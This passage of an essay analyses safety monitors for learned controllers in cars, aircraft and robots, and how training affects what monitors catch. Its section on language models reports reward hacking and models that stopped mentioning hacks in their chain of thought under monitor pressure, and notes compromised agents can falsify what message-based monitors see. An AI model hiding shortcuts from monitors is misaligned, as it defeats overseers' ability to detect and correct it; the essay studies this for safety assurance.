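Data from real sensors exist too. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera-based neural network and one lidar-based network on the same recorded scenes and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each detected. Their counts give the following rates:

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
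|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The two networks miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. This is partly because distant objects are hard for both, but the excess appears in every distance band and is proportionally largest close to the car. The correlation there is about 0.16. If dangerous failures had the same correlation, the second subsystem could make the car at most about six times safer.

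Dangerous misses may be less correlated than ordinary ones, or more correlated if they happen mainly in thick fog. The table's figures describe single moments, but a car usually gets many chances to detect an object. The figures also include partly hidden objects and objects that the car would never have hit, whereas Mobileye counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The table is a good reason not to assume that *c* is 1, but it doesn't show what *c* is for a production car.

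Earlier statistical estimates of how much test driving is necessary assumed that errors were independent. Berk et al. (2017) pointed this out and modelled dependent errors instead. Berk et al. (2018) still listed the dependence between different sensor technologies among the problems that had not been fully solved.

### A conventional program beside an end-to-end network

A carmaker can also use two different driving programs. One is an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. The other is a conventional stack, with separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. The conventional stack can overrule the network when the car is at risk of breaching a safety limit.

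The end-to-end network does not use the conventional stack's object list, so this arrangement protects against some mistakes that a shared list would pass on. But the stack's object detector is probably a neural network too. If both networks learned from the same recordings, both could fail on a kind of vehicle missing from those recordings. The handwriting experiments suggest that separate training data would help more than a different network design, although they are weak evidence about cars.

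A buyer or regulator would need to know which cameras and computers the two programs share, whether they share training data, and what happens when they disagree. The brake module in the Uber car shows that the last question is easy to neglect.

### When some of the readings are false

Separate sensors also raise the question of how many can be wrong before a monitor becomes useless. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) answers this exactly for a simplified system. The example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a simple fallback when an overload threatens. Some of the monitor's readings come from handsets, which an attacker may own.

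Suppose the attacker can falsify up to *q* readings, and the monitor doesn't know which. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can guarantee safety, without interrupting a system that is well within its limits, if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can be calculated from the readings that remain after any 2*q* are removed.

The number is 2*q* rather than *q* because the monitor has to distinguish true readings from false ones. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, at most one of which gives false readings. One reads 20 metres and the other 60. Either could be right, so the monitor cannot determine whether to brake. If a third sensor also reads 60, the distance must be 60, because at most one sensor is false. Removing any two of the three still leaves one that measures the distance. The theorem also covers readings that reveal the quantity only indirectly or over several moments.

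A monitor with just two sensors has one safe option, which is to brake whenever either reading is dangerous, but the attacker can then stop the car at will. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings let the network become overloaded at step 16. A monitor that acted on the worst explanation consistent with the readings switched to the fallback at step 13 and kept the network safe. More computing power would not remove this trade-off, because the safe and unsafe situations produce identical readings.

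#### Trusted readings and simpler limits

The condition is much easier to meet if the attacker cannot reach some of the readings. If those readings are enough to determine the quantity, all the others can be false. In Al-Eryani's six-cell network, three counters inside the base stations were enough, and the number of false readings the monitor could tolerate rose from two to six. For the motorway car, a laser wired only to the rule would be enough if it measured the gap reliably, whatever the network reported.

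The placement of sensors matters as well as their number. With only two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate two false readings if the counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one if they were far apart. Al-Eryani does not recommend placing sensors close together as a general rule, since another network could give the opposite result. An engineer has to calculate the effect of placement for each layout.

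Limiting a simpler quantity also helps the monitor tolerate false readings. It could tolerate one when it had to protect every cell, but three when it only had to limit the total load. A braking rule has a similar advantage because it needs the gap and the closing speed, but not the identity of everything on the road.

#### How far the theorem applies

The full result assumes a linear model, noiseless measurements and an instant switch to the fallback. Real traffic is not linear, and switching takes time. With noisy measurements, the condition is still necessary, but meeting it no longer guarantees safety with certainty.

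The theorem also assumes an attacker who chooses the most damaging false readings. Ordinary sensor faults are not chosen to do damage, so a monitor may cope with more of them than the theorem allows. Engineers can estimate how often random faults occur and accept a small risk, but they cannot do this for an attacker, who has no fixed failure rate.

Mistakes by a perception network fall between the two. They are not deliberate, but one mistake can corrupt every position and speed derived from the same image, and the false values may agree perfectly with each other. An engineer applying the theorem should therefore treat all the outputs of one perception network as readings that can be false together. If the braking rule has no other inputs, removing these outputs leaves it with none, and rewriting the rule cannot restore the guarantee.

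Al-Eryani draws the same conclusion about monitors that judge software agents only by the messages the agents write. A compromised agent could falsify every reading such a monitor has, so the monitor cannot tolerate even one false reading, however accurately it detects honest mistakes.

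## Whether the trip comes in time and leads somewhere safe

A braking rule with accurate readings and its own connection to the brakes can still act too late or in a way that makes things worse. The fourth premise of the independence argument assumes that neither happens. Timing depends mostly on mechanics, but choosing a safe action is much harder for a machine that cannot simply stop.

### The point of no return

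Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. A brake command takes half a second to have any effect, and the car then slows at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 10 + 33.3 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

A rule that triggers full braking 35 metres from the lorry acts too late, even if its code is correct. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes engage and hits the lorry at 10 metres per second.

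*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states, from which the backup controller can keep the system inside that set from then on. When the car is 35 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable, because the edge of the recoverable set at that speed is 43 metres from the lorry. At 10 metres per second, the edge is 13 metres away.

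In a Simplex system, the monitor checks only at intervals, but it has to switch to the backup before the learned controller can leave the recoverable set. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore describes a monitor that switches if the system could leave its safety region before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks. At 44 metres the car can still stop, but the monitor has to switch then, because by the next check the car will be at 42 metres, too close to stop.

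A common way to make sure the trip comes in time is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one cycle, and to switch to the backup controller whenever the state is outside the smaller set. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts where the learned controller's next action would take the system. This should cause fewer needless switches, but safety then depends more on how accurate the prediction is.

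A system can also have more than one backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that checks each proposed action against several backups. A car that can brake or change lanes can recover from more states than one that can only brake, though it also has to detect whether the next lane is empty.

If the monitor hands control back to the learned controller as soon as the system is back inside the boundary, control may switch back and forth, which can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The 2026 design waits until the state is well inside the boundary, and the path-tracking design waits for a minimum time.

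### One figure for the brakes

The 35-metre rule would be exactly right if the car slowed at 8 metres per second squared. The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second when the brakes and road produce a different deceleration.

| Actual deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact if the rule acts at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | The car just stops |
| 6 m/s² | 43 m | 10 m/s |
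| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 14 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | 17 m/s |

An engineer who measured 8 on a dry test track could easily have chosen 35 metres. The network probably learned to drive in a simulator, which may have used the same measurement. If so, that one wrong number would make the network follow too closely on a wet road and the rule brake too late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes an architecture with a runtime monitor whose thresholds come from testing and whose model of the world comes from the system's design. Reusing that evidence saves work, but an error in it can affect both the monitor and the controller. It would be safer for the rule's designers to measure braking themselves on bad roads and use a pessimistic figure.

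Delay uses up the same margin. At 20 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres of travel. A rule that waits for three dangerous readings in a row, at ten readings a second, acts 4 metres later than one that responds to the first. According to Al-Eryani, the time needed to estimate the state, the time needed to switch and any loosening of the limit to avoid false alarms must together fit between the trigger and the edge of the recoverable set.

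### Shields

Engineers can derive the limit from a model instead of choosing it by hand. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a shield stops a learned controller from driving a train past a fixed point on the track. It permits acceleration only if

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le D$$

Here *v* is the speed, *T* the longest time between decisions, *A* the acceleration, *B* the braking rate and *D* the distance left. The left-hand side is how far the train would travel if it accelerated for time *T* and then braked to a stop. It has the same three terms as the rear car's stopping distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

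At a speed of 20 m/s, with a half-second cycle, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the formula gives 47 metres. The earlier calculation gave 43 metres because it assumed the car held its speed during the delay, whereas a learned controller might still be accelerating the car.

A proof assistant can verify that a train that meets this condition never passes the point, whatever its learned controller outputs. The proof assumes that the train starts in a recoverable state and that its brakes deliver *B*.

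Feng and colleagues also consider a train whose exact braking rate is unknown. The shield starts with a cautious lower bound and raises it as measurements of the train's acceleration come in. If the bound rises from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 20 metres per second falls from 50 metres to 33. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic.

In this version the bound can only rise, which is sound if the brakes behave the same way throughout. A train that measured strong braking on dry rails would keep the optimistic bound on wet rails. Feng and colleagues have another version for tracks of unknown slope, in which a measurement counts for less as the train moves away from where it was taken. But the designer has to know in advance how quickly the slope can change.

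Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute shields for robots by dividing the possible states into a grid. They find the states from which the robot can always stay safe under any disturbance within set limits. The shield changes the learned controller's action only if that action and a disturbance within the limits could together take the robot out of those states. The guarantee covers any learned controller, but it depends on the model of the robot's motion and on the disturbance limits.

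The robot in Corsi and colleagues' tests discovers obstacles as it moves, so its shield has to be updated at each step. It stayed safe in all the tests. They call this unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction. The result is therefore better evidence about the program than about the model. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would need faster updates, because it covers 40 metres in two seconds.

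To stay safe between updates, the robot treats everything beyond its sensors' range as unsafe. For a car, this means never driving too fast to stop within the distance it can see. With the same delay and brakes as before, a car that can see 36 metres ahead may travel at no more than 18 metres per second. This limit would have saved the car in the opening section, which was travelling at 30. But the obstacles in these tests did not move, and a car that allowed for a child running out from behind every parked van would have to drive very slowly.

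### Barrier functions

A grid becomes unmanageable when the state has many variables. A barrier function avoids this by giving each state a single number. In one common form, the number is a safety margin *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. A monitor permits an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so the margin can shrink only in proportion to what is left. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink at up to 10 metres per second, but a margin of 2 metres may shrink at only 1. The monitor restricts the controller gradually, and the margin never reaches zero.

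This works only if the machine always has an action that satisfies the condition. Suppose an engineer uses the plain distance to the lorry as *h*. With the same α, the condition allows the car to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres away. To keep satisfying the condition, the car has to slow at 10 metres per second squared, but its brakes can slow it at only 6. The engineer has to build the stopping distance into the margin, which again requires knowing how well the brakes work.

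Another form, for systems with random disturbances, uses a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average as the system moves. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no more than the function's starting value, so a starting value of 0.001 means a chance of at most 1 in 1,000.

Some engineers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, warn that the network's guarantee can fail when the real system behaves differently from the training data. They add a check that starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by more than 1 when the barrier value rises and by less than 1 when the value falls. If the guarantee still holds, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a run.

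This limits false alarms but not missed ones. Evidence may also build up slowly. If each step raised the score by 5%, the alarm would go off after 62 steps. An alarm means the guarantee has lost support, not that an accident is about to happen, so the method looks better suited to gradual brake wear than to a sudden patch of ice. In a test on a robot controlled by a learned policy, the check and a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. It took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

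### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

A reactor trip ends the chain reaction, and a factory robot is usually harmless once its arm stops. The reactor still needs cooling and the arm may have trapped someone, but stopping is the right response to most hazards. Designers can set a cautious limit for such a tripwire, since tripping early mostly just loses production.

An aircraft has no safe state short of landing. A car can stop, but in moving traffic another vehicle may hit it from behind. The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach after a problem. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this only means a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal.

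For these machines, the protective action is a manoeuvre that may need information about the surroundings, so it can fail even when the trigger works.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS on American F-16s shows that an automatic manoeuvre can work very well. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g unless the pilot overrides it.

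Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these. Both sources come from organizations that helped develop the system, and neither compares the saves with the number of crashes it failed to prevent, so they do not give a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

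One manoeuvre suits this tripwire in most emergencies, because open sky is nearly always above the aircraft. The system also waits until a conscious pilot would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018), so it seldom competes with the pilot for control.

The pilot's failures are also largely unrelated to the system's. A blackout in a tight turn does not make the terrain map less accurate, though a faulty navigation reading might mislead both pilot and system. A neural network flying the same aircraft would probably share more with the system, such as the terrain map or the model of how the aircraft climbs. The F-16's record is therefore better evidence about timing and manoeuvres than about independence from a learned controller.

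### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked too late and then made the wrong manoeuvre.

In an analysis published by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, just after she landed in its lane. The car started to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warning, because it had tracked her standing in the next lane with the other vehicle approaching.

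The car ran over her and stopped. Its software then had to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over, and the choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. She was mostly hidden from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place.

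The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, dragging the pedestrian underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that had contributed. The car was pulling over, as it was designed to do after a different kind of accident.

A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's legs had made one rear wheel turn a different amount from the others, and the car treated this as a malfunction and stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check helped because it used wheel speeds and did not need to detect a person.

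Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. A tripwire could easily enforce that by holding the brakes on after any collision with something other than a vehicle. Holding the brakes would have been right in this case. But Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews, and a rule that immobilised a car after every false collision signal would make the friction worse.

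### The price of needless trips

A spurious trip can cause the kind of accident the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a braking rule is needed once in 100,000 hours of driving and brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. It then makes 100 needless stops for every necessary one. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the rule causes as many crashes as it could prevent.

Needless trips can also lead operators to ignore or disable a safety system. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) found that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-collision warnings, or switched the systems off, because so many were false. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, needless pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) therefore ranked avoiding nuisance to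 the pilot above recovering the aircraft.

Arithmetic supports that ranking. If a system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off for 30% of their flying, it prevents about 69% of crashes overall. A less sensitive system that prevents 90% of crashes and stays on prevents more overall.

Even 69% may be too high, because it assumes that pilots switch the system off at random. They are more likely to switch it off when flying low, where it triggers most often and is most often needed. If half the crashes would happen during the 30% of flying when the system is off, it would prevent only 49% of them. Assuming randomness here is the same error as multiplying two pfds without checking whether the failures coincide.

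Light aircraft are harder to protect without nuisance activations. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version of the system for small aircraft. In simulation, it avoided the ground in 98.45% of nearly 50,000 activations. Many of the failures occurred close to stalling speed over steep mountains, where the aircraft may have had no way to recover.

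Hook and colleagues then ran data from more than 8,000 real flights through the same system. None of these flights had ended in a collision, but the system would have activated at least once on 34.05% of them. Most of these activations were near airports, often during practice landings. The system already suppressed activations in zones close to runways. Widening those zones would prevent more nuisance activations but leave aircraft unprotected in places where they fly low.

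The trigger acts when the predicted path comes within 50 feet of the ground. In simulation, most recoveries cleared the ground by more than that, partly because the system tended to underestimate how well the aircraft would climb. The rule in the braking example made the opposite mistake by assuming better brakes than the car had. A more accurate model of the machine can reduce both early trips, which come from underestimating its performance, and late trips, which come from overestimating it.

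*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tries to avoid needless activations by adjusting a barrier function to the aircraft's flight conditions. A second barrier checks that the recovery keeps the aircraft within its limits. For the NASA system, Hook and colleagues suggest that engineers may have to accept slightly less protection to get fewer needless activations.

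## How training the controller changes what the tripwire catches

Training a controller changes which dangerous failures it produces, so it can also change the tripwire's coverage, which is the share of those failures the tripwire catches. This conflicts with the fifth premise of the independence argument, that the tripwire's effectiveness does not change when the controller does. If the premise were true, developers could measure a braking rule's coverage once and then retrain the neural network as often as they like. Winther and Fredriksen accept the premise even for an AI that keeps learning while in use.

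### Coverage as an average over failures

Any rule catches some kinds of failure better than others. Its coverage is the average of those success rates, weighted by how often the controller fails in each way:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

Here *w*ₖ, a property of the controller, is the share of its failures that are of kind *k*, and *c*ₖ, a property of the rule, is the fraction of those failures that the rule catches.

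Suppose a braking rule prevents 95% of the crashes that would otherwise happen when the network fails to brake for a vehicle ahead, but only 10% of those that would happen when it drifts out of its lane. The table gives failures and crashes per million trips for the original network and two possible results of retraining it.

| | Failures to brake | Lane drifts | Coverage | Crashes despite the rule |
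|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90 | 10 | 86.5% | 13.5 |
| Better braking | 10 | 10 | 52.5% | 9.5 |
| Better braking, more drifting | 10 | 20 | 38% | 18.5 |

In the second row, the network by itself fails one-fifth as often as before, but the car crashes only about 30% less often. An engineer who assumed coverage was still 86.5% would predict 2.7 crashes. In the third row, the network fails 70% less often than the original, yet the car crashes more.

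Coverage can therefore fall without the car becoming more dangerous. In the second row, nothing got worse because training only removed failures that the rule mostly caught anyway. The car becomes more dangerous only if failures that the rule handles badly become more common. In both cases, the old coverage figure makes the new car look safer than it is.

### A simulated driver at five stages of training

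Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated city. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved a copy at each of five stages. A separate monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It estimated how fast the car was approaching an object by comparing two successive scans from a lidar that the network did not use, and braked if the object was too close for that speed. The network and the monitor thus had the separate sensors and dissimilar designs that engineers usually ask for.

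Each of the five drivers faced the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. The default level had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor and recorded the driver's actions. They replayed those actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If they had let it brake at any time, a needless stop early in the trip might have kept the car from encountering the hazard, and they would not have learned whether the monitor could handle it.

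These are the results in default traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth stages of training, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the crash rate with the monitor on did not fall. At the second stage, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.12. At the fifth, it prevented about 0.165 and missed 0.125. The extra training reduced the driver's own crashes by 0.21 per kilometre, and the number the monitor prevented fell by about the same amount.

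The effect was larger in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth-stage driver crashed 26% less often than the second-stage driver without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A prediction that assumed coverage would stay at its second-stage level would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

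Doubling both vehicles and pedestrians raised the second-stage driver's own crash rate from 0.50 to 0.74 per kilometre, but lowered the monitor's coverage only from 0.76 to 0.74. Changing the driver affected coverage far more, so testing the monitor in harder conditions would have given little warning of that effect.

The fall in coverage is large and appears reliable, but the rise in the car's overall crash rate is less certain. Each driver made only 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip, so the 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance. The fifth-stage car did worse than the second-stage car at all four levels, but these comparisons all used the same city and the same trained network, and another training run might have produced a different result. Training as a whole did help, since the final car crashed only a little more than half as often in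 default traffic as the first one.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem exists, and do not expect their figures to apply to real cars. Their driver was immature and still crashed every few kilometres. It is hard to say whether a mature product would do better, because its developers would presumably have tuned the monitor to the failures they found in testing, but would also have trained the driver to avoid most of the easy ones.

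The simulation also left out accidents that the monitor causes. A better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if left alone, but that make the monitor brake so hard that the car behind hits it. This is another way that improving the controller could make the car less safe.

A similar warning applies to monitors that check a network's perception of the road. According to *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a monitor's measured performance holds only for the model and operating conditions used in the test, and it is unrealistic to look for an evaluation that would hold for any model.

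### Guarantees that hold for any controller

A defender of the fifth premise can answer that these monitors were not good enough. If a rule catches every failure of some kind, its success rate for that kind is 1, and training the controller cannot change it.

Shields are meant to work regardless of which controller they constrain. Corsi and colleagues call the term "learned controller" a placeholder because their guarantee covers any unverified controller.

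This answer seems right for the hazards that such a shield covers. The argument from possible perfection also still holds after retraining, because training the network does not add a fault to the rule's code. The assessor needs a new failure rate for the network but can keep the old probability that the rule is imperfect.

The tripwire does not protect against hazards outside that class. Suppose the braking rule caught every failure to brake and no lane drifts. Its coverage in the three rows of the earlier table would be 90%, 50% and 33%, and the car would crash 10, 10 and 20 times per million trips. The rule would catch every failure to brake in all three rows, so training alone would determine how often the car crashed.

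A rule simpler than a shield may also depend, without anyone noticing, on how the controller usually drives. For example, a rule might apply full braking 45 metres from a stationary lorry. With the half-second delay and the braking rate of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 43 metres to stop, so the rule works. If developers then retrain the network to finish its trips sooner and it learns to drive at 25 metres per second, the car needs about 65 metres and hits the lorry at 15 metres per second. A shield that calculates the stopping distance from the current speed would avoid this problem, though a faster car may still slide in ways that the shield's model leaves out.

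Learned safety certificates depend more directly on the controller. Cao and colleagues monitor barrier functions that must not rise on average while the machine runs under one particular policy. If developers retrain the policy, the same functions may no longer meet this condition, even if the machine and the road are unchanged. Developers can use data from the alarms to repair the certificate or the policy, but Cao and colleagues warn that repeated testing and retraining cannot guarantee that the new certificate is valid everywhere. An assessor should therefore check whether a proof assumes a particular policy before reusing it after an update.

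### Training with the tripwire switched on

In the driving simulation, the network never encountered the monitor during training. But developers often switch on a tripwire during training to keep the controller from crashing. Corsi and colleagues call this pre-shielding, as distinct from post-shielding, in which the shield protects the finished controller. If developers use the same rule for both, the network can adapt to it.

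One danger is that the network learns to rely on the rule. For example, a training program might deduct 1,000 points for a crash and 20 points for the time the car loses by braking early. In a situation where braking late always causes a crash without the rule, a network trained without it loses 1,000 points by braking late, so it learns to brake early. If the rule prevents 99% of these crashes, the network loses only 10 points on average by braking late, so it gets a better score by leaving the braking to the rule.

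The rule still works 99% of the times it is needed, as it did in testing. But it is now needed in every such situation, so the car crashes in 1% of them. An engineer who combined the rule's tested reliability with the failure rate of a network trained without it would badly underestimate the risk of a crash.

A penalty for each activation can remove the incentive. In this example, any penalty above 10 points makes early braking the better choice again. Kuutti and colleagues trained networks with such a penalty. These networks drove more safely than ordinary ones even with the rule switched off, so they evidently had not come to rely on it.

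A penalty can have another side effect: the network learns to stay just short of triggering the rule. A shield that intervenes only when necessary, like those of Corsi and colleagues, lets a controller operate right at the limit, where an error in the shield's model matters most.

The 35-metre braking rule from the previous section, for example, was based on a car travelling at 20 metres per second that could slow at 8 metres per second squared. If a network starts to brake 80 metres from a stationary lorry, the car will stop in time even on a wet road where it can slow at only 4 metres per second squared. But if training rewards short journeys and penalises only activations of the rule, the network may instead learn to wait until 36 metres and then brake hard. It then needs almost as much grip as the rule does, so both will fail on the wet road. Training has given the two components a common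 cause of failure, even though the wiring, the sensors and the rule's code are unchanged.

Developers could reduce this risk by training with a stricter limit than the one they later install. A network that learned to stay just outside a 60-metre limit would leave some margin for a rule that acts at 45 metres.

Terrosi and colleagues left open whether training a driver on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. It probably would, because the training would remove failures the monitor detects. The training could still be worthwhile, as in the second row of the earlier table, provided the undetected failures did not become more common.

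### Google's misapplied penalty

Language models provide more recent evidence about training against a monitor. Many write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers search it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out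 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have thought it had improved greatly.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept writing about hacking at roughly the same rate. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning. It does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model's training.

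The penalty was a training signal, not a hard-coded tripwire, so it could not veto an action. It matters for tripwires because it changed what a monitor could detect without making the underlying behaviour rarer. OpenAI researchers had reported something similar in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). When they added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the training reward, light pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved. Under heavy pressure, the agents kept hacking at a significant rate but no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

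Keeping the monitor out of training may not be enough to keep it effective. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even if training penalises only its final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training rewards both. Two countermeasures in the paper reduce the problem. By the same logic, a carmaker that never used its braking rule in training could still train against it if the network's reward happened to penalise short gaps.

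Anthropic has had an accident like Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A safety case that depends on keeping a monitor out of the training loop therefore needs evidence that it stayed out.

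A braking rule is harder to game than a monitor that reads text. A language model can change what it writes and still take the same shortcut, but a car has to drop back to lengthen a correctly measured gap. Rules that measure a stand-in for the harm are easier to game. At the site that monitored its firefighting water by pressure, a learned controller penalized for every low-pressure alarm might learn, without any understanding of the alarm, that closing a valve keeps the pressure up and prevents the alarm even when there is no supply behind it.

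Ordinary improvements can have a similar effect even without a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better basic training can reason more without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies.

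Training can also make a monitor more effective. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using any monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for different reasons, and it helped in every case. Developers of physical controllers might likewise train a network so that its remaining failures are mostly ones the tripwire can catch.

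### Testing the pair after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must quantitatively assess the controller and the monitor together whenever the learned part changes. Developers then have to do most of the work that they hoped to avoid by multiplying separate figures for the two.

As with the camera and the lidar, testing the rule on the situations this particular network gets wrong takes as much driving as testing the network and the rule together, about three million trips in the opening example. A better network does not reduce the driving needed. If retraining cuts its dangerous mistakes from one in 1,000 trips to one in 10,000, the rule has to catch only 99% of them to keep crashes to one in a million trips. Showing that it does takes about 300 mistakes, and collecting those still takes about three million trips.

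A company that retrained its network every month would have to repeat this each time. It could perhaps do so in a simulator that reproduced the right hazards in the right proportions, but it could hardly do so on the road.

Sorting failures by kind would take less work. Developers could measure once how often the rule catches each kind, and after an update estimate only how often the new network fails in each way. For the networks in the earlier table, they would have seen that lane drifts had doubled and correctly predicted 18.5 crashes. This method works as long as the rule catches the same share of each kind of failure, whichever network produces it. That is not true for the network that learned to drive at 25 metres per second, which still fails to brake for lorries, but now at a speed the rule cannot handle. Developers would therefore have to replay a sample of the new network's failures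 with the rule switched on, and look for kinds of failure that no earlier network had produced.

Joint testing can also change which version a developer should release. In the simulation, the fifth-stage driver was clearly the best without the monitor, but the second-stage driver had a lower crash rate than the fifth-stage driver at every traffic level when the monitor was running. Based on crash rates averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth-stage driver becomes the safer choice if the monitor is unavailable for more than about 10% of the distance driven.

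## Software agents that can act on their own restrictions

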